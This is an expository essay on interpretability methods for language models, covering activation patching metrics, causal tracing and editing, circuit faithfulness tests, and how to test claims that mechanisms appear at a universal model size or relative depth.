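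Together, these results count against mechanisms in which each extra step of a problem uses additional layers. They don't identify the mechanism the models use instead, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge. Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Its early layers seemed to process each token mostly on its own, and information from earlier tokens came together only around layer 40. Models trained from scratch on arithmetic were also an exception. They used more depth for later steps, so the architecture allows it.

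The depth score is also an average over layers, calculated from the largest effects found. It is 2 if all the effect comes from layer 2, and also if half comes from layer 1 and half from layer 3. The score can therefore stay constant even if the model takes intermediate steps on individual questions, such as the "Mars" that appeared before "red" in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Restoring a single state

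Activation patching compares three runs. The clean run uses "After John and Mary sat down, John passed the salt to", where the answer is "Mary". The corrupted run has Mary pass the salt, which makes the answer "John". The patched run uses the corrupted sentence too, but with one internal state copied over from the clean run. The measurement in each run is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and the result is the fraction of the difference that the copied state restores:

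restored fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −3.0 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run, the fraction is

(1.5 − (−3.0)) / (3.0 − (−3.0)) = 4.5 / 6.0 = 0.75

A fraction of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the answer. The fraction can fall outside this range, for instance if the patch leaves out a head that normally works against the answer.

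Copying a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted state into the clean run tests whether the clean state is necessary for it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that the two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can supply "Mary" on its own, restoring one head brings the answer back, but corrupting one head leaves the answer unchanged.

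The same guide recommends logit differences over probabilities, which exaggerate changes near the point where the model's preferred answer flips. If "Mary" and "John" are the only options, the three logit differences above correspond to probabilities for "Mary" of 0.953, 0.047 and 0.818, and the restored fraction becomes 0.85 instead of 0.75. A patch that restores 0.25 of the logit difference restores only 0.15 of the probability. A steady climb in logit difference can therefore look like a sudden jump in probability.

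The choice of metric can also change which token looks important. In an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the last token of the subject's name stood out by a ratio of 4.33 when measured by probability, but only 1.22 when measured by logit difference.

Patching is a causal test, but averaging its results over prompts can hide differences between them. A mean restored fraction of 0.75 could come from a state that restores three-quarters of the answer on every prompt. It could also come from a state that restores the answer fully on three-quarters of prompts and does nothing on the rest, which would suggest at least two mechanisms.

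Even rewording a fact can move the peak. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three phrasings, which peaked at layers 16, 12 and 20. The mean, layer 16, matches only one of them. Two phrasings of a fact about Seattle's Space Needle peaked at layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, but researchers can easily run the same check on any patching result.

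### Tracing a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is an influential warning about causal scans. It examines causal tracing, a form of patching that corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the subject's embedding. In one prompt, adding noise to "The Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Restoring the clean MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers at a time then shows which layers can bring the answer back.

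Earlier researchers had averaged these results over many facts and found a peak in the early-to-middle layers. They used that peak to choose where to edit, and their editing method, ROME, was good at replacing facts there. This seemed to confirm that those layers stored the facts.

Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) already completed correctly. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of a new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for ROME edits in GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers.

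The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. So the two averaged curves could agree even though a fact's own tracing result was almost no help in choosing where to edit it.

A ceiling effect may explain part of this result but is unlikely to explain all of it. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain, and the 94.7% probably reflects mostly the failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. Across these, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

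Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where a change can override that information, which may be possible at many layers. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong.

Later studies have mostly supported them. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe a case where the best possible edits at randomly chosen locations worked as well as retraining the full model. A successful edit at a layer is therefore little evidence that the behaviour is located there. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) also treats tracing as a poor guide and uses gradients to choose layers instead.

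Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, are more optimistic. They agree that methods based only on the output often do no better than updating the whole model, but they also looked for the layers where the model looks up a fact. For facts about athletes, these were the layers where probes rapidly got better at identifying the athlete's sport. In Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, edits restricted to the lookup layers were more robust when the question was changed to multiple-choice, and the models relearned the old facts less easily. Understanding a mechanism's intermediate steps may therefore help with editing, even if finding a peak in a tracing curve doesn't.

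*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the curves for tracing and editing success across layers. Their correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA, which fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right, and 0.33 in Dream, a similar model. The LLaDA result and the seemingly contrary one from Hase and colleagues could both hold in the same model, because Hase and colleagues compared individual facts rather than curves across layers.

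### States the model never meets

Ablation and patching can create internal states that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a disc. Suppose a model's natural states all lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Combining the first coordinate of the state (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods also moved real models' states away from their natural range.

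Some departures are harmless because they have no effect on later layers. Others can activate a pathway that the model never uses on real text, and the experiment may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), changing a single direction inside an MLP block changed a model's answer to a factual prompt. Patching the block's entire hidden state had almost no effect, so the fact was probably not stored there.

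Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured the risk that an intervention succeeds through a pathway the model does not normally use. They planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. Without an intervention, these pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. After an intervention succeeded, they switched the pathways off to see whether it still worked.

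The risk was greatest with methods that search for the most effective direction to change. When planted pathways produced unusual values in individual neurons, 81–100% of one such search's successes on a task about "he" and "she" came mostly through those pathways. Checking how far the altered state was from natural ones didn't help, because common distance measures did worse than chance on this task.

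A better check restricts each later neuron to the range of values it takes in natural runs with the same answer, then tests whether the intervention still works. This check was good at detecting pathways that produced unusual neuron values, but unreliable when each value was normal and only their combination was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on abnormal neuron values. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a verb-agreement task, but only when Liu and Chen kept the search from using the directions that normally carry the information. By this test, ordinary patching in the older models looks fairly safe, although the test can't detect unusual combinations of values.

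Zeroing a component's output carries a similar risk because zero may be far from any value the output normally takes. Replacing it with the component's output on another real prompt is usually safer. Even a well-targeted ablation, such as the one that prevented the massive activation in LLaMA3 8B, shows how a model behaves in a state it was never trained for.

### The faithfulness test

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when everything outside it is corrupted. In the John and Mary example, the researcher runs the model on the clean sentence but replaces every connection outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted sentence. If the model still ranks "Mary" above "John", the circuit can produce the behaviour even though the corrupted values favour "John". This test is much stricter than an ablation because circuits often include less than 5% of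 a model's connections, so it corrupts nearly all of the model.

Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits by using gradients to estimate each connection's importance, then searching for the smallest set of top-ranked connections that kept the usual 80% of the full model's performance.

The 80% criterion needs a precise definition, because two studies that both report 80% may have used different standards. If the full model has a logit difference of 3.0, 80% of it is 2.4. But if the researcher uses the patching formula, with −3.0 as the corrupted baseline, a circuit reaches 80% at a logit difference of 1.8.

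The 80% is also normally an average over prompts. Tigges and colleagues used 70 prompts for the name task. A circuit could match the model perfectly on 56 of them, have a logit difference of zero on the other 14, and still pass. Plotting the result for each prompt would show whether this had happened.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small changes in the method of corruption had large effects on faithfulness scores. Setting components outside the circuit to zero removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that supply it. Using their average values instead keeps this information, so the test covers only how the model favors one name over another.

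A faithful circuit may still be incomplete. If two heads can each supply "Mary", a circuit with only one of them can pass a faithfulness test. Running the full model with that circuit removed would show that another route exists, because the model would still get the answer right. Tigges and colleagues note that there is no definitive test of completeness, and that the best-known test takes so much computation that few people use it.

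### Predicting new cases

An explanation is most convincing when it predicts results that the researcher hasn't seen yet. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) come close to this with an account of self-repair. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect.

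Instead of deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues changed their signal by a controlled amount, λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it doesn't distinguish true from false, and at −1 it has the value from the opposite statement. They propose that a later component's contribution to the verdict follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

If γ is negative, the component always opposes the main signal, but less strongly as the signal shrinks. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The component contributes −2 in the normal model and +1 when the signal is gone. In an ablation, it would look like a backup that had switched on, although the same rule applied throughout.

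They fitted the lines at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was within 9% of a component's range, and the lines explained 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

This challenges Rushing and Nanda's view that self-repair is unlikely to have one explanation. It may also explain some of the noise they saw, because setting a neuron to zero corresponds to a different λ on each prompt. However, the result covers only one task, and the new values of λ lie between the fitted ones, where most smooth curves would predict accurately. Each point on the lines is also an average over prompts, so the account predicts new interventions better than new individual cases.

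For the sentence about Jack, a researcher might propose that one late head copies information about hunger from "hungry" to the last position. If so, replacing "hungry" with "sleepy" should change the answer to "sleep", and so should patching only this head's output from the "sleepy" run into the "hungry" run. The researcher can write down the expected word for each of 50 new stories, including some where the patch should do nothing, and then count the correct predictions. If 45 are right, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate on similar stories is about 78% to 97%.

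## Testing claims of a universal threshold in size or depth

A threshold claim is a claim that something appears or changes abruptly at a certain model size ("above a billion parameters, models look up facts in their first layer") or relative depth ("compression begins 20% of the way through the network"). Researchers test a size claim by comparing whole models, so each model counts as one data point no matter how many prompts they run on it. They can test a depth claim layer by layer within one model, but the claim is universal only if it holds in models with different numbers of layers.

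| Test | For a size claim | For a depth claim |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing | Several sizes close together around the jump | Readings at every layer, in models with many layers |
| Seeds | Several training runs at each size | Several training runs of each model |
| Families | The same jump in models with other data and tokenizers | The same relative depth in short and tall models |
| Metric | The jump remains on a continuous metric | The boundary stays put when the cut-off changes |
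| Alternative | A step predicts left-out sizes better than a smooth curve | Relative depth predicts the layer better than a fixed layer number |

Spacing is often the hardest test to pass, because researchers mostly use whatever sizes a developer has released. With tiny models, they can train the missing sizes themselves. For example, they could train seven sizes from 4 to 12 million parameters, each 1.2 times the last, with five seeds per size, for a total of 35 runs. Finke and colleagues report that each SimpleStories model took 12 hours or less to train. At that rate, the 35 runs would take at most two and a half weeks on one graphics processor.

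Few published thresholds pass all five tests. Even Trott, who measured when previous-token heads emerge during training in 36 models, studied only one model family.

### How a metric can create a jump

The best-known threshold claims are about what models can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls an ability emergent if performance is random up to a certain scale and then rises well above random. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric.

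Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it gets all k tokens right is pᵏ. The table shows how pᵏ changes as p rises smoothly.

| Accuracy per token | All of 10 tokens right | All of 30 tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

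Raising per-token accuracy, p, from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts accuracy on ten-token answers from 0.11 to 0.60. With 30-token answers, the same models would seem unable to do the task until p was above 0.90. The apparent threshold therefore depends on answer length as well as on the models. Quanta Magazine reported that when the three researchers measured how close models came to the right digits in addition problems, the models improved gradually with size.

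Layer scans have the same problem whenever they turn a continuous value into a yes or no. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the general case as

A(s) = P( Z(s) > τ )

where Z(s) is a continuous score at scale s and τ is the cut-off. The logit lens's top prediction is a measure of this kind. If the probability of "eat" rises from 0.30 to 0.38 to 0.46 over three layers while a rival word stays at 0.40, "eat" becomes the top prediction abruptly at the third layer.

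A cut-off can also make a steady trend look like a size threshold. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) measured how strongly changes to a prompt affect late layers compared with early ones. The ratio was 1.59 in Qwen-1.5B, 2.90 in Qwen-7B and 4.10 in Qwen-14B. A researcher who called a model "late-dominated" above a ratio of 2 would place the threshold between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, while one who used a cut-off of 3.5 would place it between 7 and 14 billion.

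### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored training checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams by accuracy, the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). All three measures started to improve once the model's training loss fell below a certain level. But this threshold is in loss rather than size, and a small model trained for longer might cross it too.

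In another reply, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained addition models from many seeds and tested them on longer sums than they had seen. It recorded the largest loss on any one token, a continuous measure, instead of whether the whole answer was right. The results still fell into separate clusters.

If seeds mostly either succeed or fail, an apparent size threshold in a study with one seed per size may be a gradual rise in the chance of success. Suppose 10% of seeds succeed at one size and 60% at the next size up. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 54% chance of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed, which looks like a threshold, and a 4% chance of seeing the reverse.

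*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during training in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. Because the measures change together, the result is less likely to be an artefact of one metric, although measures of the same model's language are not independent. These changes happen at a point in training, so they don't establish a threshold in size.

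Across many models, the evidence favours gradual change. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a reanalysis of two public leaderboards, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. However, pooling models can hide jumps, just as pooling tokens can, because the combined curve rises gradually if each family jumps at a different size. The reanalysis allowed for differences between architectures, but adjusting for each architecture's overall performance would not align jumps that occur at different sizes.

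### A reported phase transition in Qwen2.5

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports a size threshold for a mechanism. It compares three Pythia models (160M, 1.4B and 6.9B) with three Qwen2.5 models (0.5B, 1.5B and 7B) on the John and Mary name task, on continuing repeated sequences, and on recalling facts such as the capital of France.

Its main claim is about attention design. In Pythia, every attention head has its own keys and values, which determine where the head attends and what it copies. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set. Venkatesh found that Qwen2.5's circuits depend on far fewer heads than Pythia's. On the task of continuing repeated sequences, removing 2 to 6 heads did 80% of the possible damage in Qwen2.5. The same share of damage required removing 22 heads in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B.

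Venkatesh describes a "discrete phase transition" in Qwen2.5's factual recall between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, above which recall depends on a single bottleneck in the first layer (layer 0 in the paper's numbering). The table shows accuracy on 493 facts before and after removing that layer's attention. The starting accuracies are calculated from the number of facts each model recalled correctly.

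| Model | Layers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 54% | 34.5% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 61% | 1.7% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 67% | 4.8% | 93% |

The difference between 36% and 97% is large, and accuracy on hundreds of facts is a reasonable measure of it. But three models can't show that the change is abrupt, only that it happens somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A standard S-curve in the logarithm of model size passes exactly through both values and gives losses of about 72% at 0.75 billion parameters and 88% at 1 billion. A step just above 0.5 billion would give 97% at both of these sizes, and a step just below 1.5 billion would give 36% at both. Qwen2.5 has no released sizes in between, so distinguishing these possibilities would require training new models.

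The jump between the 0.5B and 1.5B models also coincides with a change in depth, from 24 layers to 28. The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, and the loss hardly changes between them.

The paper gives conflicting counts of how many heads must be ablated to cause 80% damage in the 0.5B model. One passage gives eight, but another passage and the results table give one, the same as for the larger models. If the table is right, this measure shows no transition, and the remaining evidence for the claim is the layer-0 losses and the location of the most important head, which is in layer 4 of the 0.5B model and layer 0 of the others. The text also attributes the 97% loss to removing one shared set of keys and values, while the caption attributes it to removing all the heads in layer 0.

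The damage may not be specific to facts, either. Lad and colleagues found that removing the first layer was catastrophic in every GPT-2 and Pythia model they tested. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, layer 0 also contains the most important head for the name task, as we would expect if removing that layer damages the model generally. In Venkatesh's controls, removing a random head from a middle layer did no harm on the name task, and ablations at other layers improved the 1.5B model's factual recall. These controls show that removing attention isn't always harmful, but they don't show what else removing it at layer 0 damages. Measuring the model's loss on ordinary text after the same ablation would help to answer that.

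The best control in the study is a second set of facts that all the models in a family know. For Qwen2.5, this leaves 230 facts, and the results are the same as before. For Pythia, it changes the picture:

| Model | Heads in the model | Ablations, each model's own facts | Ablations, 84 shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 4 | 93 |

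When each model is tested on its own facts, recall seems to become far more concentrated between 1.4B and 6.9B, which a less careful study could have reported as a threshold. On the shared facts, however, the larger model needs more ablations than the smaller one. As a share of all heads, the ablations needed on the shared facts fall from 94% to 13% to 9%, so the same experiment gives a third pattern.

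Venkatesh also acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating the effect of attention design would take matched models trained with and without grouped queries. The prompts were also plain sentences for Pythia but questions and answers for Qwen2.5. These differences couldn't explain a jump within Qwen2.5, but they mean Pythia can't be used to test whether other families have the same threshold.

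### Boundaries at 20% and 85% of depth

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place the boundaries of their three phases at about 20% and 85% of depth. The earlier boundary is where the first token's massive activation appears, so it has a definite location in each model. The table compares that location with the layer at 20% of depth. The figure for Qwen3-8B comes from Sun, Canziani and colleagues.

| Model | Layers | Where the massive activation forms | 20% of depth |
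|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 8B | 32 | First layer | Layer 6.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 28 | Layers 3 and 4 | Layer 5.6 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | Layer 5 | Layer 4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | Layer 7 | Layer 7.2 |

Pythia-410M and Qwen3-8B fit the rule well, but LLaMA3 8B does not. Gemma 7B has no such onset because its first token's vector is long from the start. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that the first phase lasts only one layer in some models and about 20% of depth in others, so 20% is closer to an upper limit than a boundary.

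A looser rule, that massive activations form somewhere in the first seven layers, fits all four models. This rule is easy to satisfy, but it differs from the 20% rule in deeper models. In an 80-layer model, for example, 20% of depth is layer 16. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues examined models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, though with only one prompt. The single prompt matters less because the onset layer in their smaller models didn't depend on the prompt.

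The later boundary is harder to locate because the change is gradual. The other tokens' vectors begin to grow at 40–60% of depth, and the first token's vector falls from over 1,000 times their length to under 10 times. A cut-off of 100 times would put the boundary earlier than a cut-off of 10 times. In Pythia-410M, strong attention to the first token lasts until about layer 20 of 24, or 83% of depth, which fits. In Qwen3-8B, the massive activation lasts until the last two of 36 layers, beyond 94% of depth.

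Other measurements on the same models change at different depths. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used the logit lens to answer multiple-choice questions, accuracy in the larger models stayed flat until 40–60% of depth and then rose sharply.

### Peaks that move between models

Probe accuracy doesn't peak at the same relative depth in every model either. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) looked for the layer at which a probe best detects that a model is about to state something false. That layer was at 9% of depth in GPT-2 small, 59% in GPT-2 XL and 85% in Qwen2.5-7B. The paper describes this as systematic variation with scale and architecture, but the Pythia results show no obvious trend with size. From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, the best layer was at 45%, 0%, 47% and 25% of depth. The paper warns that the 0% may be a data extraction error.

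Some of this movement is meaningless because several layers score about equally well. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), a similar probe in Llama-3.1-8B worked best at layer 14 on one set of questions and layer 28 on another. On the second set, probes at several late layers had perfect scores, so the choice of layer 28 was arbitrary. Reporting the range of layers that come close to the best score would avoid this problem.

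*Exploring Concept Depth* (2024) found that larger models tended to reach their best accuracy at earlier layers, with exceptions in the Qwen and Gemma families. This trend, if it holds, would count against a universal relative depth.

The number of accuracy peaks can also change with model size. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) gave models short texts such as "A church and organ" and trained classifiers and regressions at each layer to predict properties such as whether the two things are related or whether a four-part analogy is valid. In Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers), accuracy for two-item relations peaked once, at layers 8 to 12. In Llama-3.3-70B (80 layers), it peaked at layers 12 to 16, dipped, and peaked again at layers 25 to 33. Accuracy for analogies had the same double peak.

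Which of the large model's two peaks is new depends on whether the researcher aligns the models by relative depth or by layer number. The small model's peak is at a relative depth of 0.29 to 0.43, and the large model's peaks are at 0.15 to 0.20 and 0.31 to 0.41. The later peak matches the small model's in relative depth, which would make the earlier one new, but the earlier peak is closer in layer number, which would make the later one new. Researchers can't tell which peak is new from probe accuracy alone, but they might be able to by comparing which heads supply the information at each peak.

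Bogdan calls the double peak an emergent property of scaling, and *I have been poking around with LLMs*, a forum post on the work, reports that it recurred in Qwen-2.5-72B, which also has 80 layers. It did not recur in DeepSeek-V2.5, which has 236 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V2.5 isn't a clean counterexample, because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Still, the evidence fits a claim about 80-layer models of the standard design at least as well as a claim about size. The gap between the models with one peak and those with two also runs from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, so any threshold could lie anywhere in that more than twentyfold range.

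### When depth and parameter count disagree

Larger models usually have more layers, so most comparisons can't separate depth from size. A few model families include a smaller model that is deeper than a larger one. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, used such a pair to study what happens when a prompt repeats a word up to 30 times and then continues with "The word I keep thinking about is". The probability of the repeated word first rises with the number of repeats and then falls. Wang measures the fall as

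drop = (highest probability − probability after 30 repeats) / highest probability

and averages it over words.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Vector width | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 360M | 32 | 960 | 0.327 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7B | 24 | 2,048 | 0.138 |
| BERT-tiny | 4.4M | 2 | 128 | 0.001 |
| BERT-mini | 11M | 4 | 256 | 0.521 |
| BERT-small | 29M | 4 | 512 | 0.478 |

Depth accounts for the differences in the drop within both BERT and SmolLM2. In BERT, the drop is absent with two layers and large with four. Someone who plotted these results only against parameter count might report a threshold between 4.4 and 11 million parameters. In SmolLM2, however, the deeper model has a larger drop than the shallower one, although it has about a fifth of the parameters.

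The case for depth is not strong, though. BERT-tiny and BERT-mini differ in width as well as depth, and only the comparison between BERT-mini and BERT-small holds depth constant. The SmolLM2 gap nearly disappears when the sentence after the repeats is "The topic was", with drops of 0.267 and 0.255. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B both have 28 layers, yet their drops are 0.693 and 0.461, so depth can't be the whole explanation. Wang reasonably calls the SmolLM2 contrast "suggestive rather than conclusive".

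A researcher with small models can separate size from depth directly. A transformer with D layers and vectors of width W has about 12DW² parameters, excluding embeddings, so doubling the number of layers while dividing the width by about 1.41 keeps the total the same. For example, 4 layers of width 256 and 8 layers of width 181 both give about 3.1 million parameters. If a structure appears only in the deeper model, parameter count can't be the cause, though width still could be. A third model with 8 layers of width 256 would help rule out width.

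### Extrapolating a critical depth

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, claim that for any given width there is a critical depth beyond which extra layers make a model worse. They trained 30 models with up to 7 billion parameters. For widths from 256 to 1,536, they approximate the critical depth as

D ≈ 2.43 ln W

They then apply this formula to models up to twelve times wider than that range and conclude that GPT-3, PaLM and Llama-3 70B are 3.6 to 4.9 times deeper than their critical depth.

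The choice of formula matters a lot at that distance. Fahim and Karim also propose that critical depth grows in proportion to W^0.44. This formula fitted their measurements of how far training signals reach back through the layers much better than the logarithm did, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.60, but they use the logarithm for convenience. The last two columns below compare the two formulas after setting both to 15.2 layers at a width of 512.

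| Model | Width | Layers | Logarithm | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 3B model tested | 2,432 | 40 | 19 | 30 |
| Better of two 7B models | 4,096 | 32 | 20 | 38 |
| Llama-3 70B | 8,192 | 80 | 22 | 51 |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 96 | 23 | 61 |
| PaLM | 18,432 | 118 | 24 | 73 |

The logarithm and the power law already differ within the range of widths that Fahim and Karim fitted. At a width of 1,536, the logarithm gives a critical depth of about 18 layers and the power law about 25. For the largest models, the power law's critical depth is two to three times larger than the logarithm's, which makes those models about 1.6 times as deep as the critical depth rather than 3.6 to 4.9 times. The logarithm also fails on the paper's own 3B models, where the best one has 40 layers and the formula gives 19.

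The evidence for a threshold at small widths is also weak. At width 512, the loss was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32, so the last eight layers reversed most of the increase from the previous eight. Every model used the same seed, and differences this small could come from the choice of seed alone. The larger comparisons are more convincing, with gaps of 0.12 to 0.16, but they hold the parameter count roughly fixed, so the deeper models are also narrower. They don't test whether adding layers at a fixed width raises the loss. Fahim and Karim label the figures for the largest models as theoretical extrapolations that need testing at scale.

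### What three families out of three can prove

Suppose a threshold appears at the same place in all three families that a researcher tests. If a share p of all model families has the pattern, the chance that three randomly chosen families all have it is p³. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.37

At 95% confidence, the result therefore shows only that more than about 37% of families share the pattern. It is compatible with the pattern being absent in most families. For n families out of n, the bound is 0.05^(1/n):

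| Families tested, all with the pattern | Lower bound on the share of families |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Counting models instead of families makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Wang found the drop after repeated words in all 13 models of the main comparison, which would give a bound of 79% if the models were independent. But six of them are Qwen2.5 models, and all 13 come from five families. Counting families gives a bound of 55%.

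Pooling many measurements has a similar effect. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, proposes a general rule about which grammatical structures disappear when models train repeatedly on their own output. The pooled correlation has a p-value below one in a million, but its 85 data points are 17 language features in each of five models from three families. In the only GPT-2 model, the correlation was in the expected direction but not significant (p = 0.14). Liu points out that 17 features give a single model little statistical power, so this isn't a clear failure. If it were counted as one, two families out of three would give a lower bound of only 14% on the share of families that follow the rule.

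Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume the families are a random and independent sample. Researchers usually choose families with open weights and good software support. Many of these families also have similar designs and training methods and share web text, so a pattern that comes from the shared data could appear in all of them and be missing from a model trained on something else. A fourth family is more informative if it differs from the first three in data and design, and the researcher writes down the predicted size or layer before running the scan.
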